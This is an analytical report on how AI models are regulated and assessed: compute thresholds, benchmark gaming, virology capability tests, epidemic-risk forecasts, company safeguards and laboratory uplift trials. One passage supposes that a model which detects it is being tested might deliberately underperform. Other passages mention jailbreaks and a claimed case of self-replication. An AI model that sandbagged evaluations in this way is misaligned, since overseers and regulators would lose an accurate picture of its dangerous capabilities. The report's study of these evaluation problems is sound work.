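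The forecast's count also differs slightly from the number of regulated models. Its database includes only notable models, so it misses some, especially well below the frontier. It also includes some models above the EU's threshold that will never reach the EU market. Companies that modify an existing model may also be regulated.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will exceed it through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing much more easily around this threshold than around a fixed one, which more new models exceed every year.

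The moving threshold also fits the AI Act's wording better, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Training the largest model of 2023 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the record grew fourfold a year, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028, 5,000 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Many of the models above the EU's threshold would then be far less advanced than the leading models.

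A moving compute threshold makes sense only if a model's danger depends on how it ranks against other models. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out. For that kind of harm, the legal threshold should correspond to a fixed level of capability, and no compute threshold, fixed or moving, can keep doing that as training methods improve.

### Where compute and capability come apart

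Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in a year, exactly at the American threshold, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in three years. Developers could then reach it without any duty under SB 53. Legislators would have to halve the threshold every year to keep up, which would bring in smaller companies that the law was written to spare.

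Article 51 of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. These two developments can call for opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, which argues for a lower threshold, while cheaper hardware lets ordinary firms cross a fixed threshold, which argues for a higher one. The Institute for Law & AI warned California that a threshold could become both too low and too high at once. It also criticized SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, for having almost no way to update its definitions. SB 53's annual review is an improvement, but the legislature can ignore the review's advice.

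In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". By the formula, training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 0.8 × 10²⁴. The total of 2.6 × 10²⁴ is about a quarter of the EU's threshold, even though it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Recital 111 counts. The recital does not mention the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher, from which the student benefits. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

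Someone who modifies a finished model can also stay below the thresholds. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's rule of thumb, under which a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining an openly available model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that, and may change the risk more than training it on another trillion tokens of ordinary text would.

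Training compute does not include the computation a model uses when it works on a problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that models kept scoring higher on several benchmarks when testers gave them far more tokens to work with. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes five million tokens on one problem, it uses about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one nine-millionth of what its training took. A model below the threshold may therefore outperform one above it if it is given many more tokens.

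These objections show that a low compute figure is poor evidence of safety. They do much less to weaken the case for examining a leading company's new language model if training it took 10²⁶ operations. Legislators can reasonably use compute to find models that need testing, as long as they have another way to catch the ones it misses. The Commission can catch them through its power of designation, but SB 53 has no equivalent because legislators narrowed it to exclude every model below the compute threshold.

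### Gaming the measure

Compute has a large advantage over tests because developers know it before training begins, when they reserve chips and decide on the size of the model and the data. They can't run a benchmark until the model exists. The AI Act uses this advance knowledge to require early notice. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can be before training has finished. For a policy with a long lead time, a rough measure months ahead may be more useful than a good one on release day.

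Compute is also fairly hard to fake, because large training runs leave traces in chip orders, cloud bills and electricity use. A company can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold, or argue about which experiments count. But to stay well below the threshold, it must either use less computation than it would like or find a way to reach the same ability with less, such as distillation.

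A benchmark in a law would be much easier to manipulate than a compute threshold. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they are being assessed work towards the measure instead of its purpose. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

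A company wants a high score on a public leaderboard, but it would want a low one if high scores brought audits and reporting requirements. It could train the model to fail the listed questions or put little effort into eliciting its capabilities. A model that detects that it is being tested might also underperform without instructions to do so. Deliberate underperformance would hide a dangerous model, whereas contamination, the familiar problem with benchmarks, inflates scores and so would err on the side of caution.

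Keeping the test questions secret, as the June 2026 order does, makes it harder to train for them, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the test measures anything useful or whether officials have quietly changed the passing score. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends using several measures that constrain one another and letting every major evaluation framework expire unless somebody revalidates it. Expiry dates would suit compute thresholds too, since these go out of date even if nobody games them.

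Capability tests can also give contradictory results even when everyone is honest. Bello writes that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Two engineers with access to a company's records might disagree about its training compute by a modest factor, but they could find out why by comparing their calculations.

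The Commission has not ruled out a move towards tests. Its guidelines mention benchmarks as a possible future criterion for general-purpose models, and its research service published an external study on the systemic-risk category, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The two kinds of measure work best in sequence. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers have to run serious tests, then use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. This also weakens the incentive to underperform, because a company could not escape testing by scoring badly.

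### Forecasting the next risk tier

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, uses both compute and capability thresholds. A company whose model crosses the compute threshold sets out tiers of systemic risk, defined by what a model can do. It must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. None of the American laws requires such forecasts.

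The weakness is that each company defines its own tiers. Bello gives an example from Anthropic's separate safety policy. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met the wording of its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons on "a very literal reading", but judged that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. The change may have been sensible, since a badly worded threshold can trigger the wrong response. But nobody can score a forecast of when a company will cross a threshold if the company rewrites the threshold once a model reaches it. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, could ask companies to commit, on the day they make the estimate, to the tier's wording and the test result that would count as crossing it.

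Companies that plan for the median forecast date may also start building safeguards too late. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance of passing its next tier by March 2027 and a 50% chance by December 2027, and needs nine months to build the safeguards. If it works back from December, it will start in March, when there is already a 10% chance that it has passed the tier. To have the safeguards ready by March, it would have to start in June 2026.

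## The Virology Capabilities Test and biological safeguards

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to predict when their models will reach the next tier of risk. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI have had a harder problem because they could not tell whether a model had already reached that tier. In 2025 both companies introduced stronger safeguards without proof that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. By then a public model had matched a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a new written test. Most forecasters had not expected this until after 2030.

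### What the test measures

The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, they developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 expert virologists. The questions focus on troubleshooting, such as working out what went wrong when an experiment gives a strange result, or what to do next.

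Most earlier biology benchmarks asked for facts, as school exams do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that much laboratory skill lies in interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye. Researchers learn this tacit knowledge, which people seldom write down, more from lab meetings and hallway conversations than from textbooks. To test it, the VCT includes questions with images. The test covers dual-use methods and leaves out openly hazardous material.

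In SecureBio's multiple-response format, test-takers must select all the correct answers to get a question right. If a question listed five statements, any of which could be true, someone guessing at random would get it right about once in 32 attempts, so a score of 20% on such a test is much better than guessing.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, according to *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the questions each had answered.

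Even so, o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. A novice probably would not notice when its advice made no sense, as an experienced virologist might, and could lose weeks following it.

### Later scores

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and beat every virologist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten all the virologists before.

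The best score had therefore risen by about a fifth in the year after o3, but progress had been much faster before that. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports a result for just the text-only part, on which experts scored 21.1%, and warns against treating it as a score on the whole test. It also gives the full length as 279 questions instead of 322, so scores from different reports may not be comparable.

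The top score on the VCT is 52.0%, so the test is not saturated, but it no longer helps determine whether the best models outscore experts. Many tasks in other biology tests have also stopped providing useful information, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND. The study used a statistical method that estimates what each test item reveals about the models taking it. It also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An average over all tasks can hide such gains.

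### The 2025 forecasts of epidemic risk

A health minister cannot tell from a score of 43.8% how much more likely an epidemic has become. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute put that question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

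Participants first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, in each of which AI models had a particular capability when tested in early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year without any assumption about AI, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Some other scenarios raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' estimates rose too.

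The study also asked about safeguards, but in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert's estimate was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were in place:

- AI companies kept the weights of their most advanced models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
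- Major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

Together these measures removed about nine tenths of the increase. The 1.5% applies to the VCT scenario, so the study does not show that the measures would cut it to 0.4%. The first safeguard depends on the cooperation of every leading developer. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, anyone can privately adapt an open model, and such models are improving rapidly. DNA screening would still work against someone using an open model, because they would have to order the DNA.

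### Why the forecasters were late

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. A government that trusted the median forecast and needed two years to pass a DNA screening law would have started work in about 2029, nearly four years after o3 matched the team.

Part of the error came from underestimating what existing models could already do. According to *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills*, public models had overtaken experts many months before the test could confirm it. The participants had no long series of VCT scores to extend, so they had to guess both how capable models already were and how fast they were improving. The top text-only score quadrupled in under two and a half years, so anyone who relied on experience with a model from the year before would have guessed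 far too low.

The participants may also have overestimated the virologists. "Matching a top team of experts" sounds much harder to someone who imagines experts scoring 80% than to someone who knows that the average virologist scored 22.1%. The study does not show how many participants made this mistake.

General pessimism about AI's abilities is a less likely explanation. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey of 77 people by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found that forecasters had overestimated how much models would help novices with real laboratory work. This error, together with the overly late forecasts for the written test, would make sense if forecasters thought the two abilities were more closely linked than they are.

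The early match also makes the 1.5% harder to interpret. A forecaster who expects a result in 2032 and is asked to imagine it in 2026 may picture a world where AI has advanced much faster than expected in every respect, including in ways that help terrorists. If models then pass the test without those other advances, the condition is met in a different world from the one the forecaster imagined.

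The later survey gives some support to this reading. It took place after o3's result and asked almost the same question about 2028, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%. If participants had applied the earlier conditional forecast, it would have been nearer 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and some may not have known about o3. The middle half of their answers also ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that is much larger than the fivefold effect of the VCT result.

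### GovAI's conversion from capability to deaths

Asking people for one overall probability hides their reasons. An alternative is to break the risk into parts and estimate each one, as Righetti (2025) did for GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considered only the risk that one to five people build a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. States and larger terrorist groups would need separate models.

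The method multiplies six quantities:

1. *A*, the number of people with the relevant education and enough money.
2. *L*, the share who could build a known virus in a proper laboratory.
3. *O*, the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, without a proper laboratory and with the police to avoid.
4. *R*, the share who would try to do so in a given year.
5. *E*, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic.
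6. *D*, the number of deaths if it does.

Expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

Righetti estimated the first four separately for three groups. Where the table has an arrow, the second figure is his estimate for a future AI system that substantially helps with both laboratory work and planning.

| Quantity | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
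|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: could build a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| *O*: would also succeed in practice | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| *R*: would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(His summary table labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his totals only work if it is the share who succeed.)

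For the PhDs without AI, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 capable people. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the chance of an attempt is about 0.6% a year. The graduates add 0.2% and everyone else 0.07%, for a total of 0.87%. Righetti gives a release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.17% a year. He expects one to cause 2.5 million deaths.

His published results differ slightly from these products because they come from 100,000 simulations, each of which draws every quantity from a range. The medians are a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year and 2,000 expected deaths.

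The AI scenario begins with two test results. In a randomised trial, AI enables ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to build an influenza virus within three months. In another, a panel rates the attack plans that graduates make with AI as satisfactory. Righetti assumed that a system this capable would also help the other two groups, and that twice as many non-PhDs would try because their odds of success were better.

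The number of capable people then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups Righetti considers less likely to try. He valued the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life.

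Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates only weakly confirm Righetti's, because the reviewers had read his draft first. His work is also not independent of the Forecasting Research Institute's, because he used its survey for several of his estimates.

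### The assumptions that matter most

Most of the uncertainty comes from two quantities that have little to do with what a model knows about virology. The first is how many people with biology PhDs would try to start an epidemic each year, which Righetti estimates at 0.03 to 3 in a million. The second is how many people an epidemic would kill, which he estimates at 100,000 to 10 million. Each of these ranges spans a factor of 100, while his range for the chance that a release becomes an epidemic spans only a factor of four.

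Motive also interacts with ability. If AI raised the graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% and changed nothing else, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only the share of graduates who try rose, to one in a million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, they would exceed 100,000. Under the table's central figures, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 40% lower without the assumption that AI leads more people to try.

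No laboratory test can measure that temptation. Terrorists have rarely attempted biological attacks, so there are few cases to learn from, and intelligence agencies may hold evidence that researchers can't see. The model is most useful for finding the source of a disagreement, such as whether two people whose risk estimates differ tenfold disagree about AI or about terrorists.

Righetti's calculation starts from a trial in which people do laboratory work and does not use the VCT score. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting 43.8% on a written test into a value for *L*.

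### Written answers and laboratory skill

Many biologists object that a model can answer questions about an experiment without being able to guide anyone through it successfully. Laboratory work requires manual skills that take training. Righetti cites accounts of beginners who took weeks to learn to pipette properly, and some of the experts he interviewed said new students need months to carry out procedures even under supervision.

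The VCT results answer part of this objection. The test covers the judgement that experienced researchers usually pass on in conversation, and the models showed a good deal of it. Righetti reports a similar argument about other tests. When virologists wrote questions that they thought only people with hands-on experience could answer, AI systems did well, so perhaps the knowledge was never as tacit as they believed.

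However, the test leaves out much of what makes troubleshooting difficult for a beginner. The virologist who wrote the question has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right words. A novice has to do all that before asking the model, and then has to carry out the advice correctly. A high VCT score shows that a model can give good advice to someone who can describe the problem well and act on the answer.

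That describes a trained biologist working outside their specialty better than it describes a novice. If AI doubled the PhDs' success rate, as in Righetti's scenario, but helped nobody else, the chance of an epidemic would rise by about 70%, based on the table's central figures. In his full scenario, it increases sevenfold. The objection therefore removes most, but not all, of the estimated increase.

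Experts disagree about how much manual skill matters. Righetti's interviewees ranged from thinking that even a biology PhD would struggle with an unfamiliar virus to thinking that most novices could manage with online resources. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the existing tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, and that settling the question probably requires trials in which people do the physical work.

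### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic ranks its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). Until May 2025 it had released all its models under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. Its policy required ASL-3 safeguards once a model reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model had reached this threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the evidence:

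- Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses as proxies for weapons work, including tasks on acquiring viruses.
- Some outside testers who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.
- Sonnet 3.7 had already improved on some of these tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold or cross it.

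Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3. The tests did influence the decision, since the company judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was not near the threshold.

The policy also put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a model needs the higher level of safeguards if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. If the safeguards instead required a positive result, a company could escape its obligations by running weak tests.

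The main new safeguard was a set of separate AI models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was less concerned about single facts, which anyone can look up, than about help with a long project over many exchanges. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat the safeguards, and paid outsiders to find them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which gives staff time to notice someone copying such a large file.

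### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Under its Preparedness Framework, it rates a model "High" in biology if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to Righetti, the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argues that his AI scenario would meet that definition.

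In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High for biology. It was the first model to get that rating, according to OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. The company had already warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. But it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that this model could do so, and called the rating precautionary. Because of the rating, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dual-use requests, kept automatic monitors on at all times, and had experts review suspicious conversations.

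Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company gave the reasoning version of its next main model the same rating for the same reason.

OpenAI's public reasoning was less detailed than Anthropic's. Anthropic compared particular models and explained what had changed between them, whereas OpenAI mostly stressed caution in its statements about the rating. That makes OpenAI's reasoning much harder for outsiders to check against later test results.

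### The case for acting without proof

Both companies were about to release a product, and proof would have taken a long time. Anthropic noted that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A trial like the one in Righetti's scenario would last three months, not counting recruitment and analysis. By then the company might have a newer model and face the same question about it.

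Delaying the safeguards was also likely to do more harm than adding them unnecessarily. Suppose a company saw a 10% chance that its model had reached the level in Righetti's scenario, which involves 12,000 additional deaths a year. The expected toll would be 1,200 deaths a year, or 100 for each month the company waited. This assumes that the model is available without other protection and that criminals have no equally good alternative, so the real figure could be much lower. The safeguards use some extra computing power and block some legitimate researchers, though Anthropic tried to reduce the blocking by exempting organisations it had vetted.

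A company can also easily reverse safeguards on its own service. Anthropic said it might remove them if further study showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. Starting early also gave Anthropic time to find faults in the safeguards before they were certain to be needed. The same argument would not justify every precaution. Refusing to answer any question about viruses would be just as reversible but would do far more harm to medicine.

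Outside judgements were mostly favourable. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for classifying the model without waiting for definitive evidence. Epoch AI criticised the tests as weak but still found Anthropic "largely justified" because they left the danger plausible. Plausible danger is the right standard for a measure that imposes little burden and can be reversed. A law that restricted all biology research with AI would need much better evidence.

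A precaution of this kind has no natural end. Each new model tends to know more than the last, so a company that could not rule out danger in 2025 will find it even harder to do so in 2026. In April 2026 OpenAI was still using a biological filter, which it switched off for SecureBio's tests. When the precaution carries over from model to model, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. Nobody records the date on which a model actually crossed it, so a forecast of that date can never be scored.

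Rewriting a threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026, also makes forecasts hard to score. So does OpenAI's definition of High, because "meaningfully help" has no number attached. To lift its safeguards, a company would have to show that its model gives novices little practical help, which a written test cannot show.

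## Laboratory trials: do test scores predict what novices can do?

Researchers have to watch novices work to find out whether a model gives them practical help. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, had 153 beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. About half could use the best AI models then available, while the rest had only the internet. One of those models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but the beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the main work than those without it.

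### How an uplift trial works

Researchers run an uplift trial much as they would run a drug trial:

1. They recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about, such as novices.
2. They assign each person at random to a group that has the AI model or a control group that does not.
3. Both groups attempt the same tasks with the same time, materials and other tools.
4. Assessors who do not know which group a person is in judge the results.
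5. The researchers compare the two success rates.

Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly across the groups, so a large difference in success is probably due to the model. The control group shows how far novices get without the model. Novices can learn a lot from videos and textbooks, and without a control group, researchers would credit the model with that learning too.

In a trial, unlike a benchmark, the novice has to ask the right questions and act on the answers. A trial therefore measures what a particular kind of person can now do, which is closer to harm than a benchmark score is. Newer benchmarks still do not measure this. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan a common laboratory procedure, but does not directly measure whether they improve results at the bench. Even a trial does not show whether novices could cause harm, because participants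 use safe materials in a laboratory that someone else has equipped.

### The Active Site trial

In the experiment described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that imitated building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The organisers set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

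The control group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. They could read forums but not post. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These at first included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The companies' safety filters were off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

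In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The AI group did slightly better on single tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this pattern a positive trend.

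Because so few people finished, Hong's team also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

### What the null result rules out

A null result means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, but a difference may still exist. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers decide beforehand what size of effect would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and then test whether the data exclude it. Active Site's interval excludes a fivefold increase in completing the core sequence, but not a doubling.

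The trial's results are more informative in percentage points. The counts imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, had based his figure of a sevenfold rise in epidemic risk on an imagined trial in which AI enables ten more graduates in every hundred to make a virus. The mid-2025 models probably fell short of that level, although his imagined trial lasts three months instead of the real trial's two and involves influenza.

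Hong's team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% reliability they wanted, they would have needed roughly 350 people in each group.

Rare successes are even harder to detect. In Righetti's model, AI raises the share of people without scientific training who could build a virus from 0.1% to 1%. Even at the higher rate, a group of 77 such people would have a 46% chance of producing no successes, so a trial could easily miss the change. Among the 200 million people in that category, the same increase would add 1.8 million who could do the work in a proper laboratory.

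Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than the paid volunteers did, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though models can help interpret photographs of an experiment. But the trial was also easier than an attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

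### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, used participants' chat logs and notebooks to examine the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and method. That step can be done entirely on a computer, so a good model should be useful.

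The original records showed that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 succeeded. Many had also requested incorrect pieces of DNA and then used those. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) suggested by the original records.

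If all 60 had started with the right plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. It still suggests that better advice could have substantially increased the number of successes on this task, though completing the core sequence also required success at the other two tasks.

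### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each trial group would complete the core sequence. The table gives their median predictions.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
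| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' figure for the AI group was about three times too high, and the virologists' was nearly eight times too high. The virologists' main error was to expect 30% of beginners to succeed without AI, which is odd since biologists often stress how hard laboratory work is. They did not expect AI to make an especially large difference. Only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between the groups of forecasters could partly be due to chance, and none was statistically significant.

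The interval from the trial excludes the 15-point gap between the forecasters' overall medians, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out the ratio between those medians, 2.25. The forecasters clearly expected too many novices to finish, but the trial gives weaker evidence about how far they overestimated AI's proportional effect.

Three months later, 65 of the 77, now knowing the result, again gave Parry's team their estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

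The forecasters also said how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the group without AI succeeded, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%, about twice the original figure. If half the AI group succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%.

These increases are much smaller than Righetti's, even though a gain of 20 percentage points is twice the gain in his scenario. He assumed that AI would also help trained biologists and lead more people to try. The forecasters estimated a different outcome, which includes laboratory accidents, and helping novices would do little to make accidents more likely. A government that relied on the forecasters would therefore respond less strongly to the same trial result than one that relied on Righetti's model.

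### The protocol-writing study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger effect on a written task. It asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. It checked the scoring by testing selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

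Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that a model made success "almost five times more likely". That confuses odds with probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose 20 of 100 students finish an exercise without a chatbot and 30 of 100 finish it with one. The odds of finishing are 20/80, or 0.25, without the chatbot and 30/70, or 0.43, with it. The odds ratio is 1.71, but students with the chatbot are only 1.5 times as likely to finish. The gap between the two measures widens as success becomes more common. This table shows what an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean at three different starting points.

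| Success with internet only | Success with a model | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The odds ratio alone does not show which row applies. Active Site's result for growing cells also looks larger as an odds ratio, since people with AI were 1.25 times as likely to succeed as people without it, but their odds of success were 1.8 times as high.

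*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect on tasks that people do at a computer. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. On the VCT, novices averaged 5.1% without a model and 27.7% with one, which is above the 22.1% that virologists had averaged in their own sub-areas.

AISI and Active Site could both be right because writing instructions and carrying them out are different tasks. Active Site's control group also had eight weeks to search, fail and try again, which gave it time to make up for a poor first plan. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups eventually requested the correct materials at similar rates.

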